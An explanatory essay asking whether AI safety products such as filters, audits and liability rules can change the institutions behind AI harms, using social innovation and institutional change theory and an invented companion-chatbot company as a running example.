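# Can AI Safety Products Change the Institutions That Produce AI Harms?

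## The question and the social theory it comes from

AI safety products are tools, audits, certificates and standards offered to make AI systems less harmful. AI developers, the companies that train AI models and sell them or access to them, adopt these products, as do some of their customers. A safety product can prevent much harm without changing what made the harm profitable or merely cheap. Some social scientists who study innovation reserve the word "transformative" for changes to the institutions that generate a problem, as opposed to solutions that leave those institutions unchanged. They made this distinction while studying time banks, credit unions and ecovillages, and how much of it applies to AI safety is an open question.

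### A company that sells hours

Larkline, an invented company, has trained a chatbot for companionship. Mobile phone companies include the chatbot in their subscriptions and pay Larkline ten cents for every hour a subscriber spends talking to it. A million users each talk to it for 40 hours a month, so Larkline earns $4 million a month.

Some users talk about injuring or killing themselves, and the chatbot sometimes answers badly. Larkline buys a filter from an outside vendor that scans each message for talk of self-harm. When the filter detects it, it blocks the chatbot's reply and shows a crisis line number. Suppose it catches seven in ten of the conversations that would otherwise have gone wrong, sparing some users from harm. The vendor charges $20,000 a month, and Larkline loses at most another $4,000 in fees from the phone companies, since these conversations make up a thousandth of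 all conversation hours.

Now suppose Larkline's designers find that a sadder goodbye that makes people feel guilty about leaving raises average use from 40 hours a month to 44. That brings in an extra $400,000 a month, more than sixteen times the cost of the filter. Some users lose sleep to the added hours, and some stop seeing their friends. The filter doesn't prevent this, because chatting about nothing in particular at three in the morning doesn't trigger it. Larkline still earns more from longer use, just as it did before it bought the filter.

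The lost sleep, like the injuries, is an AI harm, meaning damage to people that comes from building or using an AI system. It is also at least partly what economists call an externality, a harm or expense that falls on someone outside the deal that causes it. Larkline made the deal with the phone companies, and the price per hour doesn't reflect anyone's health. The users are arguably not fully outside the deal, since they choose to talk, but their families and the public health service that treats them clearly are.

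Developer incentives are what a company like Larkline stands to gain or lose by its choices, through revenue, competition, law, insurance and reputation. The hourly fee is one of them. Larkline presumably had others in mind when it bought the filter, since a reported death could frighten off the phone companies or bring a lawsuit. The company's incentives are therefore mixed. They encourage it to keep people up at night, but also to prevent a death that the public would notice and trace back to the chatbot.

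An institution, as social scientists use the word, is an established rule, norm or arrangement that shapes what people and organisations do. If all chatbot companies charge by the hour, hourly pricing is an institution. So is investors' habit of judging a chatbot by how long people use it, and so is a law that gives users no compensation for lost sleep. The dominant institution in a given setting is the one that currently prevails there. Larkline's filter leaves all of these in place, so it is an incremental change, however many lives it saves. A law that made Larkline pay for the treatment of users its product had harmed would be a transformative change, because it would alter a dominant institution. A transformative change isn't necessarily better than an incremental one, since a badly drafted liability law could do less good than the filter.

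### The TRANSIT project

The vocabulary comes from transformative social innovation theory, which researchers at 12 institutes in Europe and Latin America built between 2014 and 2017 in an EU-funded project called TRANSIT. According to the project's *Final Report Summary*, the EU asked in 2013 for more systematic study of what social innovation could do about unemployment, stagnating economies and shrinking public budgets.

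In *Transformative Social Innovation and (Dis)Empowerment*, Avelino, Wittmayer and colleagues (2017) cited José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission, who expected social innovation to bring "immediate solutions" to pressing social issues. They were sceptical, arguing that large social problems are interconnected and that piecemeal, short-term solutions can have side effects that make the original problem more persistent. The project's researchers therefore asked how, to what extent and under which conditions social innovation contributes to transformative change.

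To find out, the team studied 20 international networks and about 100 local initiatives connected with them, in more than 25 countries. The networks included credit unions, ecovillages, hackerspaces (open workshops for building hardware and software), Slow Food (which promotes traditional ways of producing and eating food) and an association of basic income advocates. For the three networks that Avelino and colleagues describe, researchers averaged 31 interviews, 50 hours of observation and 40 documents each. The team also built a database of more than 450 turning points in the histories of over 80 initiatives.

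Two papers matter most for the theory. *On the agency and dynamics of transformative social innovation* (Haxeltine, Jørgensen et al., 2016) gives a first list of twelve propositions, written while the project was running. *Towards a theory of transformative social innovation* (Pel, Haxeltine et al., 2020) gives a revised list, published after the project ended. The lists number their propositions differently and sometimes disagree in substance.

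Pel and colleagues define social innovation as a change in social relations that brings new ways of doing, organising, framing and knowing. "Doing" covers practices and technologies, "organising" covers rules and who makes decisions, "framing" covers the meaning people give to an activity, and "knowing" covers skills, learning and how people judge results.

A time bank has all four. *TSI-Narratives* (Weaver, Dumitru and colleagues, 2015) describes how members help one another with things from dog walking to piano lessons. An hour of help earns one credit, whatever the skill involved, and a credit buys an hour of help from another member. A broker oversees the exchanges and keeps the accounts, usually with special software. Members learn to see an unemployed neighbour as someone with something to give. The organisations that support time banks have developed ways to monitor how time banking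 affects the people involved.

The definition requires neither good intentions nor good results. Avelino and colleagues argue for leaving both out, and cite fast-food restaurants and the internet as social innovations that nobody intended to be social.

A social innovation becomes transformative when it challenges, alters or replaces dominant institutions in a particular setting. These conditions differ considerably in strength, since a protest outside a bank challenges the banking system but may alter nothing. Avelino and colleagues used a stricter definition, taking "transformative" to mean an irreversible, persistent adjustment in a society's values, outlooks and behaviour. Pel and colleagues dropped the irreversibility requirement. They allow for degrees of transformation and accept that some institutional changes are too local or limited to count, but they give no rule for setting the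 threshold.

They also insist that nobody changes everything at once. An initiative that challenges one institution relies on others and so helps sustain them. Many of the initiatives in the study set out to change how people relate to money, food or nature, but left relations between men and women largely unchanged. Haxeltine and colleagues go further, arguing that one cannot challenge an institution without reproducing other parts of the existing order. So for any innovation, one has to ask which institution it changes and which ones it depends on. Larkline's filter vendor, for instance, depends on the practice of selling software by subscription and on Larkline's continued ability to pay.

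### Four propositions about institutions

Pel and colleagues group their twelve propositions under four headings: relations inside an initiative, the networks around it, institutional change, and the wider historical setting. Four of the propositions (4, 7, 8 and 9 in the 2020 numbering) concern what happens when an innovation has to establish itself among more powerful organisations.

**Proposition 4** is that an initiative's effect depends greatly on who else is active in the same area and how settled their relations with one another are. Some are allies, such as charities, foundations and community groups. Others, such as regulators, public agencies and established businesses, tend to keep things as they are. They may support the initiative, resist it or co-opt it by adapting it to their own purposes.

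Social enterprises that hire people who have trouble finding jobs show how a field can change an idea. In the radical version of the idea, the enterprise runs on different values from an ordinary business and aims to emancipate its workers. In the more businesslike version, it is an efficient stepping stone and succeeds when workers move on to regular jobs. Pel and colleagues found enterprises hovering between the two. Supporters, officials and the enterprises themselves all reshaped the concept, and individual enterprises had to keep adapting their operations to the latest policy arrangements. Pel and Bauler (2017) note that researchers frequently report such enterprises giving way to isomorphism, the tendency of organisations to become like the established ones around them, or to "capture" by incumbent institutions. A stepping-stone enterprise may well get more people into jobs than a radical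 one would, but it doesn't change the hiring practices that kept them out.

**Proposition 7** is about finding an institutional home. Established institutions have recognition, money, the trust of other organisations and ways to store what they learn, all of which new initiatives lack. Pel (2023) later described institutionalisation as marking the gap between local, often fragile projects and lasting social structures. An initiative usually needs a legal status, a funder or a host to cross that gap. But the host may belong to the order that the initiative criticises, so the initiative has to weigh security against independence.

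British time banks found such a home in the tax and benefits system. Related schemes called local exchange and trading schemes, whose members earn credits that they can spend on goods as well as services, had once been offered much worse terms. When the MP Chris Davies asked about them in Parliament, Roger Evans replied for the government that the benefits system treated the credits exactly like other earnings (Hansard, 1996). Work in the schemes also counted under the rule on 16 hours of paid work. A person on benefits who repaired a neighbour's fence for credits could therefore lose money.

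The British authorities treated time banks differently. They came to recognise time banking as distinct from both employment and volunteering, Weaver and colleagues report, and gave time banks charitable status. Timebanking UK, the national membership organisation, reached a deal under which, according to TRANSIT, the state does not tax the exchanges and people on benefits can take part without penalty. Timebanking UK's *Claimants get go ahead from the Department of Work and Pensions* (2015) announced that by November 2015 the ministry had told every job centre in the country about the benefits of time banking.

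The protection covers only time banks that keep to the strict definition, so the organisations behind them have a reason to police their own members. Weaver and colleagues conclude that the rules that protect time banks can also stifle innovation. Avelino and colleagues report a worry that rigid definitions and differences between jurisdictions could stop people from spending credits outside the time bank where they earned them. Working more closely with public authorities also brought paperwork and a risk of drifting from the original mission.

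It did not bring secure funding. Grants were mostly short-term, and brokers spent time seeking them that they could have spent on exchanges. Growth was also limited because a single broker cannot oversee many more than 250 members. Britain had around 300 time banks when the researchers studied them.

Relying on job centres also has a subtler drawback, which shows in how the movement presented itself. Time banking began as a challenge to the idea that only paid employment has value. In its announcement about the job centres, Timebanking UK recommended time banks partly because they help people towards paid employment. A time bank can do both. But job centres exist to get people into jobs, so a time bank that relies on them for new members has some reason to stress its help with finding work, which again pulls it towards being a stepping stone.

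According to **Proposition 8**, initiatives that want to change institutions need to use several strategies at once and revise them as circumstances change. Pel and colleagues list five: running a local alternative alongside the existing system, lobbying and protesting for reform, inserting parts of the initiative's idea into existing arrangements, building a wider movement with a common voice, and working on norms and ways of life. British time banks have used at least three. They run their own exchanges beside the ordinary economy, they negotiated with the tax authorities, and they have worked with health trusts, the police and local councils.

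The strategies can conflict. An initiative that works closely with established organisations gains access to money and influence, and TRANSIT holds that without such contact it has much less potential to transform wider society. But the same contact can leave the initiative dependent on the arrangements it set out to change. Some strategies are also not open to everyone. Supporters of a basic income can argue for it, but ultimately a government has to introduce it. Similarly, Larkline's filter vendor can sell software and lobby for a liability law, but it cannot pass one.

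Proposition 9 is about what sociologists call institutional logics, the general rules that govern a sector of society. Avelino and Wittmayer, in *Transformative Social Innovation and its Multi-Actor Nature*, distinguish sectors by whether they are public or private, formal or informal, and for-profit or non-profit. The state is public, formal and non-profit. The market is private, formal and for-profit. Community life (households, friends and neighbours) is private, informal and non-profit. Charities, co-operatives and social enterprises fall between these three sectors.

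According to the proposition, initiatives work on dominant institutions by learning across these logics and moving elements from one to another. A time bank, for example, adds accounts and a unit of exchange, which are closer to the market, to help between neighbours, which belongs to the community. In Britain the state then adjusted its benefit rules to accommodate time banks. Pel and colleagues call this permission for benefit claimants a small but important change in the dominant logics. It does seem small, since it covered one type of scheme and Timebanking UK counted only a little over 30,000 members in 2015.

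Haxeltine and colleagues had made a much stronger claim four years earlier, that nobody can challenge, alter or replace dominant institutions while staying within the dominant logics. If they are right, a safety product that a vendor sells to a developer at a market price cannot be transformative by itself. It would also need something from outside the market, such as a legal duty to use the product or a public right to see its results.

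Their own cases do not settle the question. Credit unions lend money and take deposits within the market while questioning the profit motive. Ashoka, a network that supports social entrepreneurs, also deliberately works within the market, but a representative of the European credit unions criticised it for treating the entrepreneur as a lone hero. Haxeltine and colleagues concede that a lot depends on how one defines a logic, and the 2020 wording drops the word "cannot". The softer version is easier to defend but less useful for predicting whether a market product can change the market.

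### What the theory's authors say it cannot do

Pel and colleagues acknowledge that their sample overrepresents successful and visible innovations, as most studies of innovation do. They chose networks that were already present in several countries and that belonged to one of three currents of thought: alternative economies, low-impact living, and open source. These criteria favoured progressive and uncontroversial initiatives and excluded notorious cases, and presumably also the many projects that folded before anyone noticed them.

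So the theory can describe how an initiative comes to change an institution, or fails to, but not how likely either outcome is. Haxeltine and colleagues say that established institutions will most likely capture an innovation and that transformation is the exception. They base this on their general view of power and their reading of the cases, and they give no count. If anything, their sample leans towards successes, which should make transformation look more common than it is.

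A second weakness is more serious for anyone interested in harm. The theory measures change in rules and institutions, and Pel and colleagues admit that it has no clear account of substantive, material change in the systems that innovators want to transform. A law requiring Larkline to publish a monthly safety report would alter an institution, but Larkline's users might sleep as badly as before. The filter prevents injuries but alters no institution. Anyone who applies the theory to AI therefore has to track what happened to the institutions separately from what happened to the people.

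The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule something out, so that an observation could in principle refute it. Haxeltine and colleagues offered their propositions as provisional explanations from which others could derive testable claims, and say they did not intend the propositions themselves to be testable in this sense. The revised list of 2020 did not go much further, and Pel and colleagues write that it stops short of identifying chains of causality. For example, it is hard to imagine a history that would contradict the claim in Proposition 4 that an initiative's impact "depends greatly" on the actors around it. The propositions are more useful as questions to ask about a case, because they cannot show whether a given safety product will change an AI developer's incentives.

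### How well it fits companies that sell safety

Some of the researchers' findings have little relevance to AI safety vendors. Most of the initiatives studied wanted to change society. Pel and colleagues selected for this ambition and report that it was pronounced throughout the sample, although Haxeltine and colleagues describe hackerspaces and some ecovillages as mainly concerned with their own members' needs. A vendor may not want to change society. The company that sells Larkline its filter wants Larkline to renew the contract, and it doesn't need a view on payment by the hour. Many of the initiatives also began among activists and volunteers. Three of the twelve propositions deal with how such groups keep up their members' motivation and sense of belonging, so we can learn little from them about a firm with salaried staff.

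The grassroots origin also matters for proposition 7. A time bank starts out independent and poor, then looks for institutional support. A safety vendor has that support from the start, because its customers are the developers whose conduct is at issue, but it may lack independence. A time bank that loses the favour of the benefits office can carry on in a church hall with a paper ledger, which many time banks in Spain used anyway, whereas a vendor that loses its customers has to close. The evidence from the 20 networks probably understates how much such dependence can constrain an organisation.

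The theory otherwise fits AI safety products well. Avelino and Wittmayer state that any kind of actor can start a social innovation, with any motive. The project's cases ranged from community groups to participatory budgeting, in which local governments let residents decide how to spend public money. A profit-seeking vendor can therefore start a social innovation, as can a standards body, an insurer or a safety team inside a developer. Researchers can ask how their products affect the surrounding institutions without first establishing that they mean well.

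It is less clear whether software can itself be a social innovation. Avelino and colleagues contrast a new social practice or relation with a new technology or product, which suggests that it cannot. Pel and colleagues count technologies among the new ways of doing. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider the relations that a product brings with it. The same filter code could affect those relations differently depending on who can see its records. If only Larkline can see them, it has a better chatbot, but its relations with everyone else stay much the same. If the contract gives a public hospital the right to inspect them, doctors learn something new about the company and can act on it.

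The definition is so broad that, awkwardly, Larkline counts as a social innovator too. It has given a million people a new kind of relationship, with a machine whose maker earns more the longer they stay, and it may well change how people keep one another company more than the vendor of its filter will.

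## How to tell a transformative change from an incremental one

An argument that AI safety products cannot change institutions is useless if it is true by definition. Suppose that a product "leaves incentives intact", that this means forever, and that the incentives are part of the institution behind the harm. It follows that the product cannot change the institution, but only because of how the terms were chosen, so nothing Larkline does could count against the conclusion.

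Social scientists have had much the same problem. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, observe that nearly all definitions of an institution include persistence, which helps explain why scholars have explained stability better than change. Greif and Laitin, whom they quote, described a self-enforcing institution as one in which each person's behaviour is the best response to everyone else's. On that definition, any change has to come from outside. Greif and Laitin tried to solve this by arguing that an institution's side effects can widen or narrow the range of situations in which it sustains itself. Mahoney and Thelen object that this argument can't be used to predict which side effects will matter. They instead treat compliance as something that varies. People can change an institution from within by how they interpret, stretch, enforce or neglect its rules.

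Products that fit a developer's incentives at adoption are the uncertain cases, because some may later change what the developer earns, owes or risks. Larkline bought its filter because it was cheap and deaths are bad for business. Five years later, the filter's records might have become evidence in lawsuits, or Larkline might have used the filter to persuade legislators that the company needs no supervision. We can only tell which from what actually happened, so the product has to be assessed at least twice, at adoption and some years later.

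The opposite mistake is to count any change in incentives as transformative. The filter changes Larkline's incentives by slightly lowering its risk of a lawsuit. If that were enough, every safety product would be transformative. Avoiding both mistakes requires naming the institution in question, such as payment by the hour, and saying in advance what would count as changing it.

### The size of the step

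The oldest useful distinction is between small and large changes. The political scientist Charles Lindblom compared two ways of choosing a policy in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Under the "root" method, officials first settle which values matter and then analyse the alternatives against them. Under the "branch" method, they choose values and policies together by comparing a few options that differ only slightly from existing policy. For example, an official using the branch method to address inflation only has to decide whether slightly steadier prices are worth slightly fewer jobs this year, not how much price stability matters compared with employment in general.

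Lindblom thought officials mostly use the branch method and are often right to. Small steps let them learn from each result and undo mistakes. People who disagree about ultimate aims can also agree on a small step. A Larkline manager and a campaigner who wants to ban companion chatbots could both support the filter.

But the size of a step doesn't show whether it leaves a dominant institution in place. Suppose a law made chatbot companies pay 5 per cent of the treatment costs their products cause, and the share rose by 5 percentage points every year. Each rise would be incremental in Lindblom's sense, yet after 20 years the companies would pay all of these costs. Lindblom himself argued in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that a quick succession of small changes can alter the status quo more than a rare large one. Conversely, if every chatbot company installed a self-harm filter tomorrow,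 that would be an enormous step, but they could all still charge by the hour.

*Incrementalism* (Bendor, 2015) finds that hardly anyone now practises Lindblom's method as a whole, but that its parts are flourishing in fields such as computer science. One part is local search, which looks for improvements close to the present position. Its weakness, well known to computer scientists, is that a search that accepts only improvements stops when no nearby change helps, even if a better position exists further away. Larkline could test a thousand small changes to its contracts, keep those that earn more, and never arrive at a flat monthly fee if every arrangement between hourly and flat pricing earned less than the present one.

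### Whether a reform shifts power

Lindblom's officials can take a long series of steps without deciding where they lead. André Gorz, an Austrian-French socialist, cared more about the direction. He published *Strategy for Labor* in French in 1964, when some on the left feared that higher wages would prolong capitalism by making it more bearable. People now raise a similar worry about AI safety products. Engler and Engler recount in *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* that Gorz called the fear about wages "fossilized thinking". He argued that workers who refused every partial victory would never gain the strength for a complete one.

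He did think that some reforms were dead ends. He distinguished reformist reforms, which are limited to what the existing system can accommodate, from non-reformist reforms, which start from human needs and, if they succeed, give the people who sought them more power at the expense of those who held it. His favourite example of the second kind was workers' control over production. Engler and Engler find him ambiguous on the exact standard, and he allowed that the same demand could lead to either kind of reform. For example, a programme to build 500,000 homes could enrich private landowners, or the state could expropriate the land and run the housing as a public service.

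Gorz also cared about how people won a reform. Winning a pay rise through a bitter strike shows workers what they can do, whereas being given the same rise by their employer doesn't. Some critics conclude that the content of a reform hardly matters, since only the struggle transforms anything. Gorz's defenders can reply that some reforms make the next struggle easier. For example, workers who keep their health insurance when they lose their jobs risk less by standing up to an employer.

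Gorz wanted to end capitalism, an aim few people who write about AI audits share. We can still use his criterion without that aim, by asking whether a change gives the people who suffer a harm more power over the people who cause it. Larkline's filter does not do this, but a committee of users' families with a veto over product changes would, even if it approved every change in its first year.

Such a committee could also be very small. Marques, Morgan and Richardson's *Social innovation in question* separates scale from radicalism, distinguishing wide structural change from targeted innovations, which can either complement existing institutions or be radical. It also uses the label "instrumental" for social innovation that rebrands an older agenda to make it more appealing. An example would be Larkline renaming its complaints desk the Larkline Safety Institute.

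### How additions become a new institution

Gorz expected partial victories to sharpen the conflict between workers and owners. Mahoney and Thelen argue that institutions can change fundamentally without a sharp break. Britain's Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the House of Lords, then a chamber of hereditary aristocrats, but never did. A Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one began appointing members for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most hereditary members around 2000. Mahoney and Thelen describe the resulting chamber as a champion of individual rights. It is still unelected, though, so whether the change counts as fundamental depends on what one objected to in 1900.

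They name four ways institutions change. In **displacement**, new rules replace old ones. In **layering**, people add new rules on top of the old ones or beside them. For example, European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions introduced voluntary private ones alongside them, hoping these would gradually draw support away. **Drift** happens when circumstances change and nobody updates the rules, so the same rules have a different effect. Japan's Liberal Democrats held on to power partly by not giving cities more seats as people moved there. In **conversion**, people use existing rules for a new purpose.

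According to Mahoney and Thelen, which of these happens depends on whether defenders of the status quo can block change and how much room the rules leave for interpretation. If defenders can block change, reformers will probably have to settle for layering where the rules are tight, while loose rules are open to drift. If defenders are too weak to block change, displacement is more likely under tight rules and conversion under loose ones.

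If this is right, and AI developers are strong enough to stop a liability law, we would expect reformers to add standards, audits and reporting duties alongside existing law. If a safety measure is an add-on, we could therefore infer a good deal about the balance of power when it began, but not much about how much it could eventually change institutions.

Layering brings substantial change when the additions alter how the original institution works or make it harder to sustain. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of school vouchers, which leave neighbourhood schools open but may over time disrupt their local funding. Larkline's filter takes no money, customers or political support away from hourly pricing. A certificate for chatbots that let people sleep might take some of these away if phone companies paid more for certified chatbots. This is hard to judge so far because gradual changes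 often become visible only over decades, and AI safety products haven't existed that long.

### Fitting in, and being taken over

Most vendors aim to sell a product rather than rewrite rules. In *What is protective space?* (2012), Adrian Smith and Rob Raven examine how new green technologies move from protection, such as subsidies and research grants, into ordinary markets. They call the conditions that decide whether a technology survives in those markets its selection environment. These include industry structure, existing infrastructure, users' habits and public policy.

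An innovation can "fit and conform" by becoming competitive on existing terms, or "stretch and transform" if its supporters change those terms. Solar panels could compete with coal by becoming cheaper, or their supporters could win a tax on carbon. The vendor of Larkline's filter can lower its price, or it can lobby for a law that requires a filter in every companion chatbot. The law would change the selection environment and bring the vendor many customers, but it wouldn't change payment by the hour.

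Smith and Raven's distinction also covers what happens to the product, which the other theories mostly leave out. Suppose an early version of the filter also cut off conversations after midnight. Larkline would lose money on every hour it blocked, and might well refuse to buy the filter until the vendor removed that feature. The vendor would then have made the filter fit Larkline's incentives by removing the part that conflicted with them.

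Capture occurs when established interests go further and take over an innovation so that it serves the arrangement it was meant to change. Pel and colleagues mention it among the "shadow sides" of social innovation. In *A Transitions Studies Perspective on the Social Economy*, Pel and Bauler (2017) explore capture among the social enterprises in Flanders that hire people who have trouble finding jobs. In a 2016 conference paper with other TRANSIT researchers, they observed that attempts to institutionalize transformative ideas tend to end in "a grey zone between transformation and reproduction".

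One of Mahoney and Thelen's cases shows how capture can work. In the early 1980s, a Socialist government in France passed laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up forms of staff representation inside each firm that competed with the unions and weakened them further.

A measure that starts out weak can also become strong. When the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, opponents made sure that it was weak. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the country ended up with what Mahoney and Thelen call one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. So we can't predict a measure's fate from its first few years. This fits Gorz's view that opponents can hollow out any gain unless its supporters keep pressing.

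An institution can capture an innovation only if someone meant the innovation to change something. Larkline hasn't captured its filter, because nobody designed the filter to challenge hourly pricing. Larkline would be capturing an audit if campaigners had designed it to expose the harm chatbots do and Larkline turned it into a badge for its advertisements.

### Four questions to ask of a safety product

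The four questions below combine these writers' ideas with the economics of externalities. None of the writers proposed a test for AI safety products.

*Who pays for the harm afterwards?* Larkline has a financial reason to prevent lost sleep if it has to pay for it, but needs some other reason if users and the health service still pay.

*Who can observe and decide?* This question applies Gorz's concern with power to companies. It covers both observing and deciding because a regulator may see a harm without being able to stop it, and a board with the power to stop a harm may never hear about it.

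*Would the effect last if the company's goodwill ended?* Goodwill here means a willingness to do things that are neither profitable nor required, which a new chief executive can quickly end.

*Does the change make a larger one easier or harder?* A measure that changes little by itself may provide evidence, allies or habits that a later reform needs. It may also lead people to think they don't need that reform.

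A safety measure counts as transformative if its effect would outlast the company's goodwill and it either moves the cost of the harm to the developer or moves decisions to people who don't profit from the harm. Any other measure is incremental for now, or at most slightly transformative, and its long-run importance depends on the answer to the last question. Here are the answers for five changes that Larkline might face.

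| Change | Who bears the cost? | Who can observe and decide? | Lasts without goodwill? | Effect on larger change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm filter | Users, families, health service | Larkline and the vendor observe; Larkline decides | While it pays | Unclear |
| Paid audit that Larkline may publish or not | Users, families, health service | Larkline and the auditor observe; Larkline decides | No | Probably harder |
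| Compulsory incident reporting | Users, families, health service | A regulator observes; Larkline decides | If regulators enforce it | Probably easier |
| Strict liability | Larkline, for harm that victims can prove | Courts observe afterwards; Larkline decides | Yes | Unclear |
| Nonprofit board with power over Larkline | Users, families, health service | The board decides, and observes what it can | Depends on the charter | Unclear |

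Even a callous chief executive might keep the filter, because it costs Larkline at most $24,000 a month, including lost fees, and protects the company from a scandal that could cost far more. But if the phone companies stopped caring about deaths, Larkline would have little reason to renew the contract.

The **audit** is weaker evidence than it looks because Larkline controls publication. Suppose a good chatbot passes an audit nine times in ten, a bad one passes half the time, and a phone company initially thinks Larkline's chatbot is equally likely to be good or bad. If Larkline has to publish the result of a single audit, a pass should raise the phone company's estimate that the chatbot is good to 64 per cent. If Larkline can instead secretly hire up to three auditors, who judge independently, and publish only the first pass, even a bad chatbot will get a pass seven times in eight, and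 the same certificate should raise the estimate only to 53 per cent. The certificate could still impress a legislator who doesn't know about the other auditors, so it probably makes a larger change harder.

**Compulsory reporting** ends Larkline's control over information about serious injuries, which is a small institutional change. It also gives the public and the courts evidence they could use to press for further change. Much depends on enforcement. Mahoney and Thelen note that workplace safety in the United States has varied widely between presidential administrations under the same laws, depending on how vigorously the safety agency enforced them. Much also depends on how the law defines an incident, since a law that covers injuries would probably miss lost sleep.

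**Strict liability** makes a company pay for harm its product causes, even if the company was careful. Whether this changes Larkline's behaviour depends on how much of the harm leads to successful claims. The sadder goodbye earns Larkline an extra $400,000 a month. Suppose it causes $600,000 worth of harm a month. If victims recover all of this, Larkline loses $200,000 a month and should drop the goodbye. If they recover only a third, Larkline pays $200,000, keeps the other $200,000, and has no financial reason to stop. Leaving legal fees aside, Larkline breaks even when victims recover two thirds of the harm. People who have only slept badly may find it hard to prove that a chatbot was the cause.

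A **nonprofit board** could order Larkline to drop the sadder goodbye and forgo the money. Users would still bear any remaining harm, and they would depend on the trustees' goodwill instead of the managers'. That is an improvement only if the managers and investors cannot dismiss the trustees or amend the charter. The trustees would also have to find out about the goodbye, possibly from the managers who proposed it.

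### Where the theories disagree

Strict liability and the nonprofit board both count as transformative by this test under the right conditions, but they would not both count as transformative under every theory behind it.

Mahoney and Thelen would call strict liability displacement if it replaced a rule requiring victims to prove carelessness. Smith and Raven would say it changes the selection environment, because a chatbot that harmed fewer people would become cheaper to run. Gorz would have been more suspicious, because he thought any reform could lose its force if a government decreed it and left officials to run it. He might have been reassured that the law gives each victim the power to sue, or he might have objected that individual lawsuits don't teach people to act together.

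They disagree more sharply about the board. It moves power from investors to trustees, not to the users who lose sleep, so by Gorz's standard it changes little. Mahoney and Thelen would probably call it layering, because it adds a charter on top of ordinary company law. In Smith and Raven's terms, the board shelters Larkline from the market without changing it, since rival companies still charge by the hour and can use sad goodbyes too. A board could therefore transform Larkline but not its industry, and it might not reduce the total harm much if users moved to the rivals.

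The theories also conflict on how open reformers should be about their aims. Someone might promote voluntary audits in the hope that they will lead to a liability law. On Lindblom's view, this person need not mention the law, because people can agree on a step without agreeing on where it leads. Gorz insisted that reformers make the difference between their own aims and those of their moderate allies central to the debate. Mahoney and Thelen describe reformers they call subversives, who follow the rules, hide how much they want to change, and wait.

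Concealing the further aim can help, since Larkline is more likely to cooperate with an audit if it doesn't see it as the first step towards a lawsuit. But supporters who don't know about that aim may stop campaigning once the audits begin. Engler and Engler report that social movements often lose people this way after a partial win, and sometimes never get them back.

### Why transformative does not mean better

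A law barring all lawsuits against chatbot companies would be transformative in the general sense, because it would remove an established institution, the right to sue. But it would also move costs from the companies to the people they harm, and users would presumably be worse off. Gorz's criterion excludes such a law because it takes power away from the people harmed, and the four-question test excludes it because it shifts costs onto them.

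Even a measure that passes the test can do harm. Suppose a liability law made Larkline pay for any injury that followed a conversation about distress. The cheapest response might be to end the conversation whenever a user mentions feeling sad. That would cut off some users who were in no danger but had nobody else to talk to, and users in real danger would no longer see the crisis line number.

An incremental change can also prevent more harm because it comes sooner. Suppose bad answers from Larkline's chatbot cause 100 serious injuries a year, and the filter prevents 70 of them, starting now. A good liability law would prevent 90 a year, but it would take eight years to pass and has only a one in four chance of passing. Over ten years, the filter prevents 700 injuries. The law alone would prevent 180 if it passed, or 45 on average after accounting for the chance that it fails.

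Now suppose the filter makes legislators complacent and cuts the law's chance of passing from 25 per cent to 15 per cent. That lower chance adds at most 18 injuries on average over the ten years, so buying the filter is still clearly right. The answer would change only if the law prevented a much larger harm that the filter doesn't address, such as lost sleep among a few hundred thousand users, or if the filter delayed the law for generations.

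## How a company's incentives limit what a safety tool achieves

The comparison between the filter and the law rests on the assumption that the filter would prevent 70 injuries a year for ten years. In practice, Larkline decides how well its filter works. A stricter setting blocks more harmless conversations, and someone has to review the filter's mistakes and update it as teenagers invent new slang. Larkline will do more to keep the filter effective if that is cheap or if neglecting it is expensive.

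Several researchers have built mathematical models of choices like this one. The models are too simple to predict what any real company will do, but they make it easier to see which assumption produces which result.

### Doing the visible minimum

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI developer, a customer that builds the developer's system into its own business, and a regulator that can punish harm only if it has evidence. For Larkline, the customer would be a phone company.

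The developer moves first and makes two choices. Auditability, written t, is how easy the developer makes it for others to check its system, for example by keeping records and allowing tests. Mitigation, written e, is how much it does to reduce harm. The phone company sees both, decides whether to adopt the system, and then chooses how closely to monitor it, written m. If it adopts, the developer's payoff is:

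B − c_t(t) − c_e(e) − λF × q × (p + Δ)

B is what the developer gains from the sale, and c_t(t) and c_e(e) are the costs of auditability and mitigation. The rest is the expected penalty. λF is the size of the penalty, q is the probability of harm, and p is the probability that the developer's records and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence. Δ is the extra exposure from independent auditors, whose access the developer doesn't control. The probability of harm is θ without mitigation, and each unit of mitigation lowers it by one unit until it reaches zero.

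The customer insists on some minimum level of auditability before it will buy. The developer meets this minimum exactly, because going further would cost money and create evidence against itself. It then chooses this much mitigation, up to a maximum of θ:

e = (λF ÷ k_e) × (H + Δ)

Here k_e is the cost of mitigation, and H is slightly larger than p. A developer that reduces harm pays fewer penalties, and p accounts for this advantage. Reducing harm also gives the developer's customer less reason to look closely, so any remaining harm is less likely to come to light. H includes both advantages. The formulas are p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm) and H = p + (1 − p) × βm ÷ (1 + βm), where α and β are how much evidence auditability and monitoring yield, respectively.

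The customer monitors until looking harder would cost more than it could expect to recover:

k_m × m = κ × q × β × (1 − p) × δ ÷ (1 + s)

In this condition, k_m is the cost of monitoring, κ is the cost of the harm to the customer, δ is the share of κ that the customer can recover with evidence, and s is the cost of switching to another developer. A phone company that has built Larkline's chatbot into its app can't credibly threaten to leave, so it gains little from finding out what the chatbot does.

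Burnat and Davidson define **proxy compliance** as meeting the minimum auditability exactly while choosing less mitigation than would be best for society. The best level is the smaller of 1/k_e and θ. Larkline would fit the definition if it filed the safety report that phone companies ask for and left its filter on the cheapest setting. A company can do this without lying. The definition is very broad, since even a developer that stopped just short of the best level would count.

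In the paper's numerical example, θ is 0.6, the minimum auditability is 0.2, and the penalty, the costs and the other constants are all 1. The best level of mitigation is 0.6, which removes all harm. With high switching costs (s = 9) and no independent audit, the developer chooses a level of only 0.23, and expected harm is 0.37. Lower switching costs (s = 1) make the customer monitor more closely, and expected harm falls to 0.27. Adding an independent audit (Δ = 1) reduces expected harm to zero.

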